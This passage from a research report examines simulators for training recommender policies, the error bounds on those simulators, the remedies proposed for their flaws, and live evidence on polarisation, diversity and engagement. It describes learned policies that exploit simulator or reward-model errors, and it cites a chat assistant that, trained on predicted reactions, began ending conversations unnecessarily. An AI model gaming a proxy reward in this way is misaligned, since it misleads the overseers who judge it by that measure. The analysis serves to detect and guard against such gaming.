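Suppose a modeller has a set of candidate policies whose real values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The simulator adds an independent error to each value, also with a standard deviation of 1, and the modeller picks the policy with the highest simulated value. On average, the winner does as follows:

| Candidates | Simulated value | Real value | Real value if 1% of candidates exploit a flaw |
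|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | −1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | −3.0 |

If the simulator's errors are purely random and vary as much as the policies' true effects, then on average half of the winning policy's apparent advantage over the average candidate is luck. Searching through more candidates still helps, and a modeller who knew both standard deviations could correct the estimated advantage by halving it.

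In the last column, each candidate has a 1% chance of exploiting a mistake in the simulator. A policy that does so has a simulated value of 10 and a real value of −3, and it is always selected if it is among the candidates. That happens about 10% of the time with ten candidates and almost always with a thousand, so here more searching makes the outcome worse. A reinforcement-learning algorithm can search far more than a thousand policies, so it is likely to find such a flaw if one exists.

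Ordinary accuracy checks can easily miss the flaw because 99% of the candidates are unaffected. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, similarly argue that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still mispredict one crucial step, which a policy can learn to reach repeatedly.

Shi and colleagues found that a powerful learning algorithm easily overfitted their simulator, doing well there and poorly on the real site. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trains agents to carry out tasks for a user played by a language model. When the simulated user's replies were nearly deterministic, the training reward stayed high while the agents' real competence fell. More varied replies largely prevented this.

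The evidence from recommenders that assume the wrong choice model is weaker. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) introduces SlateQ, a method that estimates the long-run value of each item and weights these values by the chance that the user picks each item. In one test, simulated users read lists from top to bottom, while SlateQ assumed a different choice rule. A version based on Q-learning, which assumes the best possible recommendations in future, beat random recommendations by 4.1%. A version based on SARSA, which estimates the value of the policy currently in use, beat them by 4.3%. Q-learning had done better than SARSA when the choice rule was right, and the paper attributes the reversal to Q-learning exploiting the error. But the difference is tiny, and two other Q-learning versions gained about 4.8%. All of them did better than the myopic policy, which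 gained 2.3%.

### How small errors accumulate

Even without any search, a simulator can misjudge a policy because each period's error affects the next. The simulation lemma, a standard result, bounds the total error. If the reward in each period is between 0 and 1, and a reward $t$ periods ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one now, a policy can earn at most $1/(1-\gamma)$.

Let $d$ be the largest total variation distance between the real and simulated probabilities of what happens next, in any situation. This distance is the most by which the two can disagree about the probability of any event. If a user has a 97% chance of returning tomorrow in reality and 96% in the simulator, and everything else is the same, the distance is 0.01. Provided the simulator has the right rewards, the lemma states that

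$$\left|V_{\text{sim}} - V_{\text{real}}\right| \le \frac{\gamma d}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this limit is too pessimistic over long horizons. The usual proof adds a new error of $d$ every period, so that eventually more than 100% of the probability is wrong. Lobel and Parr instead track how much of the probability the simulator still has right, which is at least $(1-d)^t$ after $t$ periods. With $d = 0.01$, that is 90% after 10 periods and 37% after 100. Their limit is

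$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-d)}.$$

For $d = 0.01$, the two limits compare as follows:

| Discount $\gamma$ | Highest possible value | Standard limit on error | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

If each period is a day, the rows correspond to planning over roughly ten days, a hundred days and almost three years. The standard limit in the last row exceeds the highest possible value, so it is useless.

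Lobel and Parr also prove that no tighter limit holds in every case. Translated to a platform, their example has a real user who stays forever and gets a utility of 1 each period. The simulated user is identical except for a 1% chance each period of leaving for good and getting nothing from then on. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the real user's discounted total is 100 and the simulated user's is about 50. The worst case is therefore an ordinary mistake about when people leave, which is one of the hardest things to learn from logs.

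Other mistakes of the same size do much less damage. If the simulator is wrong about a user's mood 1% of the time and moods reset every day, the total error at $\gamma = 0.99$ is at most about 1 out of 100. Errors also matter less when comparing two policies if they affect both equally. A simulator that underestimates both by 50 still ranks them correctly. Lobel and Parr show that the policy chosen in the simulator falls short of the best policy by at most twice the value error. Over ten days, this limits the loss to about 1.7 out of 10. Over a hundred days, it guarantees almost nothing, though the chosen policy won't necessarily be bad.

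A modeller can't measure $d$ with a validation test, because $d$ is the worst error in any situation, including those no log contains. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the limit that averages the error over the situations the policy visits in the simulator, so mistakes elsewhere don't count. In the version in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the limit also grows with the distance between the new policy and the one that collected the data. Both versions are more realistic, but a modeller still can't assume that a simulator that fits well under the old policy will fit well under a very different one.

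The lemma also assumes that rewards are the right measure of success. If the simulator's rewards are off by at most 0.01 per period, this adds at most 1 out of 100 to the error at $\gamma = 0.99$. But engagement can differ from utility by much more than that, and the difference would remain even if the simulator predicted engagement perfectly.

### What the remedies assume

One remedy is to train the policy in many plausible simulators at once, so that it can't rely on the mistakes of any single one. *Sim2Rec* (2023) uses 15 simulators learned from data. This works if some of them are right where others are wrong. If all 15 are learned from the same logs, they may share errors, and *Sim2Rec* reports that policies exploited errors common to the whole set. The previous section described three rules for when users leave, two of which were hard to tell apart after six months. A set of 15 simulators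 that all use the first rule would still miss users' growing boredom, so the set should include different rules as well as different parameter values.

Another remedy is to penalise unfamiliar recommendations. In Shi and colleagues' simulator, the policy ranks products using a vector $a$, and past vectors were mostly small. They therefore reduce the reward $r$ for large ones:

$$r' = \frac{r}{1+\rho\,\max(\lVert a\rVert - \mu,\, 0)}.$$

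With $\rho = 1$ and $\mu = 0.01$, an action vector of length 0.51 earns only two thirds of its normal reward. On the real site, policies trained with this penalty always led to more sales than those trained without it. Using the penalty assumes that good policies are close to past ones, which may be false for long-run welfare. For example, a platform that has always matched users to the nearest provider has no record of redirecting them to keep another provider from leaving. The penalty would reduce the reward for a policy that did this, even if it was the best one.

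A policy can also adapt to real users after deployment. *Sim2Rec* trains a component that infers from people's behaviour what kind of user each one is, and the policy uses this to adjust its recommendations. This assumes that real users resemble some mixture of the simulated ones and that their behaviour reveals the differences early enough for the policy to adapt. Clicks can reveal a person's tastes within a few sessions, but the person's threshold for leaving the platform becomes visible only when they leave, too late for the policy to respond.

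Dann and colleagues propose correcting the simulator itself. An adversary searches for the policy $\pi$ whose simulated value differs most from its real value, and the simulator learns to reduce that difference:

$$\min_{\text{simulator}}\ \max_{\pi}\ \left|V_{\text{real}}(\pi) - V_{\text{sim}}(\pi)\right|.$$

In control tasks, this reduced errors in the situations that mattered most by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained only in the simulator came close to the best possible result. A recommender platform, however, would have to collect real responses to the adversary's policies, which would mean showing users recommendations chosen because nobody could predict their effects.

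The most common safeguard is to release a policy in stages. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), companies usually let reinforcement learning control only a narrow part of a system and add shadow tests, live experiments and monitoring. In a shadow test, the new policy processes real requests, but users don't see its recommendations. YouTube tests new versions of its learned policy on a small share of traffic before launching them more widely.

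A simulator can help a platform decide which policies to test on live users. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026) suggests this use and finds simulation least trustworthy when the real effect is close to zero. Suppose 20 of 100 policies would improve a platform, and the simulator predicts the right direction for 77% of them, the accuracy of the Shopify simulator described earlier. If the platform tests only the policies that look good in simulation, it runs about 34 tests instead of 100, and nearly half of the tested policies are good. It also discards about five good policies. If the simulator doesn't model providers, the discarded policies are likely to include some that help users by keeping providers on the platform.

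*Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) explains why a staged release may not reveal problems early and on a small scale, as it is meant to. When a new policy serves only a small share of users, providers continue to adapt to the old policy that serves everyone else. The test therefore measures the new policy under conditions shaped by the old one, which often favours the old policy. A policy whose benefits depend on providers changing what they make may fail such a test and still be better after a full launch.

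### Policies tested on real users

Relatively few simulator-trained policies have been tested on real users. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that many papers labelled "real-world" report results only from simulators or past data. The live tests below mostly measure sales or engagement over no more than a few weeks.

Shi and colleagues built the simulator Virtual Taobao from about 400 million records, collected by running a random ranking policy for some of Taobao's users. One neural network generates customers and their searches. Another predicts whether a customer will buy, turn the page or leave. A ranking policy trained in the simulator earns a reward of 1 for each purchase. In live tests, 10.1% of the pages this policy produced led to a purchase, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% for two policies trained directly on the same records. Revenue was more than 2% higher.

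These are useful gains for a shop, but both competitors were simple regression models, so the result doesn't show that the policy beat Taobao's normal search engine. Shi and colleagues give neither the length of the tests nor a margin of error. They also examine how quickly a simulator goes out of date, using further simulators built from data collected a day, a week and a month later. A policy trained in a simulator that used a simpler method of imitating customers did worse than random after a month, while one trained with their own method held up better. None of these measures shows whether customers were happy with what they bought.

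The SlateQ experiment on YouTube's homepage lasted three weeks and involved a small share of users. The new policy ranked videos by expected engagement over the following days, while the existing one considered only immediate engagement. Users' sessions had more engagement time under the new policy, and the difference was statistically significant throughout. The live policy learned from YouTube's logs, and the developers used simulation only to design and test the method, although people often cite SlateQ as a success for simulation. The experiment therefore supports using simulation to develop algorithms. It also shows that planning ahead can raise engagement, but it did not measure whether users valued the extra time.

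Tomasi, Cauteruccio and colleagues (2023) describe a more direct test at Spotify in *Automatic Music Playlist Generation via Simulation-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model of listeners on sessions in which the songs were in random order, which avoids much of the selection bias in ordinary logs. They then trained a policy to build playlists that the simulated listeners would play to the end, and evaluated it with a second, more detailed listener model. This is an easy way to catch a policy that exploits errors in the first model, provided that the two models don't share those errors.

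Tomasi and colleagues compared four policies with Spotify's existing one in a week-long test with 2 million users. The trained policy's listeners completed 10% more tracks per session, but the confidence interval ran from 27% fewer to 47% more. The policy could therefore have been much worse than the existing one, yet they treat the lack of a significant difference as evidence that their approach works.

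The comparison among the four policies is more encouraging. Random playlists did worst both in the simulator and on the live platform, a simple similarity rule did better, and the trained policy performed about as well as one that ranked tracks by their predicted chance of completion. This last result is expected because the listener model used for training ignores track order, which makes ranking by predicted completion the best policy in that simulator. Reinforcement learning could not improve on it. The test is evidence that the model can predict which tracks listeners will finish in the short term, but it is not evidence that a simulator can find policies with better long-run effects.

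*Sim2Rec* reports a seven-day test at the ride-hailing company DiDi, where the users were drivers. Its policy, which adapts to users, achieved a 6.9% improvement, compared with 0.1% for a policy trained across varied simulators without this adaptation. This is the best live evidence here for adapting to users. But the policy's reward was the number of orders minus the platform's costs, and drivers may complete more orders by working longer hours. Whether they were better off would depend on their earnings, hours and alternatives.

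The most recent large deployments use a simpler kind of simulated feedback. OneRec, the recommender of the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, trains on a learned score that predicts how users will respond to a video, without simulating what they do afterwards. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), adding this score raised watch time by 0.21% on the main app and 0.71% on a lighter version. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares training on a learned score with training on real feedback from users. On the main app, the live results were:

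| Training signal | Time in the app | Likes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned score | +0.269% | +6.552% |
| Real feedback | +0.299% | +2.435% |
| Both | +0.283% | +7.010% |

The report warns that policies can exploit errors in a learned score, yet the policy trained on such a score did almost as well on time in the app as the policy trained on real feedback, and better on likes. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of simulated feedback, because the real signal was based on viewing duration and so put less emphasis on likes. It also doesn't show which policy was better for users, who might value a video they liked more than a few extra seconds in the app.

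Language-model simulators have less live evidence behind them. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, trained one on short-video logs and used it to teach a small recommender. For each user history, the recommender proposes several items, the simulator predicts a rating for each, and training favours the items with the highest ratings. A log can't provide this comparison because it records responses only to items that were displayed. The small recommender matched or beat much larger models on public shopping and review data. However, each reward covers only the next item, and the simulator leaves out providers and how the platform distributes exposure, so the method doesn't test long-run effects. *SimRec* (2026), which trains a recommender that can also ask the user questions, leaves evaluation with real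 people to future work. Such evaluation matters because most of the simulators in *UserArena* badly misjudged the size of a live effect.

A policy that exploits a measure in the simulator can also score well in a live test that uses the same measure. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), developers trained a chat assistant on a model that predicted when users would leave a "love" reaction. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, moderate training raised the rate of these reactions by 9.7% and aggressive training raised it by 28%. But the aggressively trained version also began to end conversations unnecessarily. It scored highest on both predicted and real reactions, so a team that looked only at reactions would have launched it. A recommender team can reduce this risk by measuring at least one live outcome that the policy was not trained on, such as answers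 to a satisfaction survey.

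## Comparing simulated long-run effects with evidence from real platforms

Researchers have also studied ordinary recommenders on real platforms, and we can compare their results with simulation predictions. Some of these studies test a simulated mechanism, such as whether seeing like-minded posts changes people's opinions. Others only measure an outcome similar to the simulated one, and the two may match for unrelated reasons.

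### Polarisation in simulations and experiments

In *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 studies. They separated simulations from empirical studies, which use data from real users, and noted which studies compared groups that got different recommendations. They write that polarisation emerges consistently across studies of social media, but their summaries of those studies suggest otherwise. In nearly all of the ten simulations that deal with polarisation, recommending like-minded people or content increased it under some conditions. None of the five controlled experiments with real people found a significant overall effect.

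The best known of these experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. In one, some users got a chronological feed instead of a personalised one for three months. They used the platforms less and saw less uncivil content but more political and untrustworthy content. Their polarisation did not change significantly. In another, Facebook considerably reduced the like-minded political content that more than 20,000 users saw. This did not change how polarised their beliefs were by any measure the researchers used.

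These experiments test a mechanism used in many of the simulations, where users who meet move their opinions closer together unless they disagree too much to begin with, and the recommender arranges more meetings between people who already agree. If users at 0.4 and 0.6 on an opinion scale both move to the midpoint, they agree after one meeting. Real users saw a different mix of posts for months and their opinions hardly changed, so rules like this probably make opinions far too easy to change, at least for voters in an election year. A recommender could still change opinions more slowly by changing what everyone else posts. The experiments could not detect that, because the users' friends were writing for an audience whose feeds were mostly unchanged.

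### Diversity depends on the comparison

Pappalardo and colleagues find that recommenders in online shops and streaming services tend to widen the range of things each person consumes while making consumption overall less diverse. This is the diversity paradox from the Amazon simulation described earlier. Lee and Hosanagar also found it in a field experiment, among customers who got recommendations based on what similar customers had viewed or bought.

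Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, found the reverse on Spotify. For two weeks in 2019, 852,937 subscribers who had never played a podcast there saw a row of ten suggestions. One group saw podcasts that a model chose based on their music listening, while the other saw the podcasts most popular among people of their age, gender and country. Personalisation raised the number of podcasts streamed by 29%. The average listener's podcasts covered a narrower range of categories (11.5% lower entropy), but differences between listeners grew by 6%.

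Part of the conflict probably comes from what each experiment compared personalised recommendations with. Suppose four users would each find a different item on their own:

| Recommendations | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | User 4 | Different items consumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | C | D | 4 |
| Most popular item | A | A | A | A | 1 |
| Personalised | A | A | B | B | 2 |

Personalisation halves the number of items consumed compared with no recommender, but doubles it compared with a popularity list. Lee and Hosanagar's control group got no recommendations, while Spotify's got popular podcasts. At the furniture retailer Wayfair, where the control group also got popular items, personalisation again made purchases more diverse overall. The simulations fit this pattern. Purchases in the Amazon simulation became more concentrated than with no recommender, and in the simulation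 by Chaney and colleagues, the popularity recommender made users most alike. Exceptions include a music store experiment in which most recommenders increased sales diversity compared with having none.

The agreement is only about outcomes, because the Spotify experiment had no feedback loop. The recommendations stayed the same for the two weeks, and the row disappeared once a user had played or followed a podcast. The experiment therefore resembles a simulation in which the recommender trains only once, and it can't show whether repeated retraining makes people more alike.

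The measure of variety is also unreliable when people consume so little. Users who listened only because of the personalised suggestions played an average of 1.5 podcasts. A single podcast with four category tags gives its listener an entropy of 1.39, the same as four single-tag podcasts in different categories. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the narrowing comes from podcasts with fewer tags. The direction of the effect also depends on whether people who played nothing are included. If they are included with an entropy of zero, personalisation raised average entropy by 21%, because it turned more of them into listeners.

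A longer experiment tested an assumption behind one of the simulations. In the model of filter bubbles by Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, people are unsure what they will like, and trying an item teaches them about similar ones. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, examined this on MovieLens, a non-commercial site where people rate films and get suggestions. For each of 1,006 users, they took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and randomly divided them into three sets of similar quality. For six months they treated the sets as follows:

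| Set of films | Share that users watched |
|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.2% |
| Shown only in surveys asking how good users expected them to be | 1.4% |
| Shown in the surveys and eligible for recommendation | 3.0% |

Making people think about a film had little effect, while recommending it raised the chance of watching to two and a half times the baseline, close to the tripling Zielnicki and colleagues estimated for Netflix. Recommendations also led people to look up a film's details. When users were unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more certain and moved their expectations towards the site's prediction. So at least part of the bonus a choice model gives recommended items reflects useful information. The split between information and attention is less clear, because recommended films also appeared on the home page, possibly many times.

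Aridor and colleagues also found that people expected similar films to be of similar quality, and they found some evidence that watching one film made people more certain about others like it. These results support the simulation's account of how people learn, but they do not show that this learning narrows what people watch, because none of the experiment's hypotheses concerned variety. If people had learned nothing about similar films, the simulation's explanation for narrowing would have been wrong, even if real users' viewing did narrow.

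### Extreme content on YouTube

Studies of whether YouTube leads people to extreme videos have reached conflicting conclusions. Pappalardo and colleagues describe one audit, using 100,000 automated accounts, that found more recommendations from extremist or conspiracy channels, particularly for accounts with very right-wing histories. Another, with 360 accounts, found that the recommender steered users away from political extremes.

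Bots that blindly follow recommendations don't show what a person would have watched otherwise, and records of real viewing omit the recommendations that people ignored. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020) used browsing records from 309,813 Americans over the four years to the end of 2019 and found no trend towards more extreme videos within a session. This is evidence against a rapid shift towards extreme viewing, but the recommender could still have offered extreme videos that most people declined.

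Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined the two approaches. They took viewing histories from 125 real users, including 93 heavy viewers of far-right channels, and ran the following experiment for each:

1. Four logged-in bots watch the same 60 videos that the user watched, so YouTube has the same information about all of them.
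2. One bot continues with the next 60 videos from the user's history.
3. The other three follow recommendations. One takes the top video in the sidebar, one a random video from the sidebar, and one a random video from the homepage.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the user. The difference was small for centrist users and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. There was little sign of drift over the 60 videos. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to copying a centrist user's viewing. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90.

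This fits half of the amplification paradox that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reproduced in their simulation, because real users watched content at least as extreme as what the recommender would have given them. The other half fits less well, because their simulated users who picked at random drifted towards the extremes, whereas bots trained on centrist histories mostly got non-partisan videos. The most likely reason is that the simulation used plain collaborative filtering, while YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 and said the changes cut viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%. The mismatch is therefore evidence about the simulated recommendation policy rather than the simulated users.

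Hosseinmardi and colleagues attribute the difference between the user's path and the recommended one to the user's preference. But the real users had also been choosing from YouTube's recommendations, perhaps for years. If those recommendations had gradually made someone's tastes more extreme, this method would count the result as the person's own preference. The experiment also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and bots have no tastes that could change, so it tests how the recommendation policy responds to a viewing history but not whether preferences drift.

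### Do recommendations change what people believe?

Testing for drift requires human participants. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a site built to look like YouTube. Some participants got balanced recommendations and others got slanted ones. The slant affected which videos people chose but had little effect on their political attitudes.

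Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. That is long enough to rule out a large immediate effect, but a small one could still matter. In an earlier version of the study, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that academic experiments can't detect very small effects. Even an experiment with 4,500 people in each of two groups could reliably detect only shifts of about 0.06 standard deviations or more. If each session shifted opinions by 0.02 standard deviations and the shifts never faded, 50 sessions would add up to a full standard deviation. If nine tenths of the accumulated shift faded before the next session, the total would never exceed about 0.022. The YouTube results are compatible with both, so they can't settle whether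 a simulation of several years should assume that shifts last or fade.

Longer studies have had to give up some experimental control. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) used a year of viewing records from people surveyed at the beginning and end. It compared 52 people whose attitudes had become more extreme with 286 whose attitudes had not changed. The first group watched more videos about gaming, technology and vehicles, while the second watched more comedy, music and films. A year is a useful length for studying drift, but the study did not assign people's recommendations, so the difference in viewing may be due to existing differences between the groups.

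*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) tests a simulated feedback loop more directly. The study modeled a ranking that rewards engagement, simulated it, and then had hundreds of people use rankings that changed in response to their activity. It found that the loop amplified extreme content. Testing the same loop in simulation and with real people is the best way to find out whether simulated people react as real ones do. But a short experiment can't show whether anyone's views would have changed after a year.

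Pappalardo and colleagues describe a platform-level experiment that ran for several years with nearly two million Twitter users. Compared with a chronological feed, the personalised feed amplified mainstream right-leaning politics more than left-leaning politics, but did not favour the far left or far right over moderates. This result concerns what people saw, so it doesn't show whether they changed their minds.

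### Engagement and what users say they want

The evidence that engagement can diverge from what people value is stronger. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for users with those a chronological feed would have shown them. The ranking amplified emotionally charged tweets that were hostile to other groups. Users said these tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they did not prefer the political tweets the ranking selected. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, used a browser extension to compare people's feeds with tweets from the accounts they followed, and also found that the recommender favoured emotional and toxic tweets.

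These audits contradict any simulation that equates engagement with utility, at least for political content on Twitter. They do not confirm the explanation in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, where people keep consuming on impulse after they would rather have stopped. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* suggests another explanation for X (formerly Twitter). Democrats reply to posts that conflict with their values to argue with them, and the algorithm learns from those replies to show them more such posts. The researchers say this loop still needs a causal test.

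The two explanations call for different remedies. If people are arguing, a platform could give less weight to replies. If they find the content hard to put down, it might need to limit session length. A modeller can include both kinds of user and check which policies help in each case. An experiment that randomly varied the weight given to replies would show whether the argument loop exists. If hostile posts remained just as common, the argument explanation would be wrong, even though the audits had found the outcome it predicts.

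These audits compare two selections of posts at one point in time, so they don't show whether satisfaction falls further over time. A simulated decline over two years would need separate evidence. An experiment on X during the 2024 US election has a similar limitation. Changing how much animosity people saw measurably affected them, but an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain noted that the study was short and took place when political feelings were unusually strong.

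### What remains when the treatment ends

To find out whether an effect lasts, researchers can give two groups of users different policies for a while, then give both the same policy and keep measuring. This removes the direct effect of the original policies, so if the groups still differ, either the users have changed or the recommender has learned different things about them. To tell which, researchers could then give both groups recommendations that ignore personal history, because the groups would still differ only if the users had changed.

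The Spotify experiment included a follow-up of this kind, covering the eleven weeks after it ended. The differences in listening and variety shrank quickly, and some disappeared. Holtz and colleagues had suggested that personalisation might change people's preferences, because it also affected which podcasts they found outside the recommended row. The follow-up suggests that two weeks was not enough to change them, but this evidence is weak because Spotify showed all users far fewer podcast suggestions for part of that time. Pappalardo and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a six-week study of playlists, where nudges made people explore more at first but the effect gradually wore off.

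The sleep-reminder campaign described at the start of this report lasted one week and had a more durable effect. Luo and colleagues followed 200,000 users for eight more weeks:

| Period | Increase in overall use | Increase in late-night use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | 2.1% | 13.8% |
| Weeks 1 to 6 | 0.8–1.0% | 3.6–6.9% |
| Week 8 | Not detectable | 3.6% |

The effect in the first week was in the same direction as the lasting effect but much larger. This pattern also doesn't fit simulators in which the effect of past exposure fades at one constant rate, such as the model of tempting and wholesome items. To fall from 13.8% to 3.6% in eight weeks, the effect would have to shrink by about 15% each week. At that rate, it would still have been 11.7% after the first week, but the real figure was at most 6.9%. A better model would combine a reaction that passes quickly with a smaller change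 that fades slowly.

Luo and colleagues attribute the slow part to the recommender. After the campaign, feeds contained more videos about games, anime and sport, which tended to appear in the same feeds as celebrity videos. The number of videos people play is the number recommended times the share they choose to play, so the researchers checked both. The mix of recommendations had changed, and users could not have caused that unless the recommender responded to them. But people also played a larger share of what they were shown in almost every category. That could mean the recommendations suited them better, or that the users had changed.

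Another possibility is that people who stay up later want different videos. If viewers watch more gaming videos at night, extra late-night use would change the mix in their feeds even if the recommender learned nothing new about their tastes. Comparing feeds at the same hour would help rule this out.

This experiment still comes closer than the others to testing the simulated feedback loop, because a brief change in the recommendations altered the data and was followed by a lasting change in the feed. In the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, the loop's effect grew with each round of retraining, but in this experiment the effect on use shrank. The two studies measure different things, so this result does not refute the simulated one, but it suggests that new data can weaken the effect of an earlier change. A modeller could check this by giving recent behaviour more weight when the simulated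 recommender retrains.

Effects can also build up over time, as in the advertising experiment that Mladenov and colleagues cite. That experiment is better evidence of slow change in users than anything in the Spotify follow-up. Occasionally effects reverse, as in the YouTube and Facebook tests of content quality described earlier. A simulation that predicts a reversal after a change in quality is therefore plausible, but predicting the right direction would not confirm its explanation. Viewing could recover because users come to trust the platform more, because dissatisfied users leave, or because providers start making better videos.

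Most of these long experiments also measure use rather than welfare. Luo and colleagues interpret the extra viewing as a sign that the recommender was matching people's tastes better. But the campaign was meant to help those people go to bed, and the researchers did not ask them whether they were glad they had stayed up.
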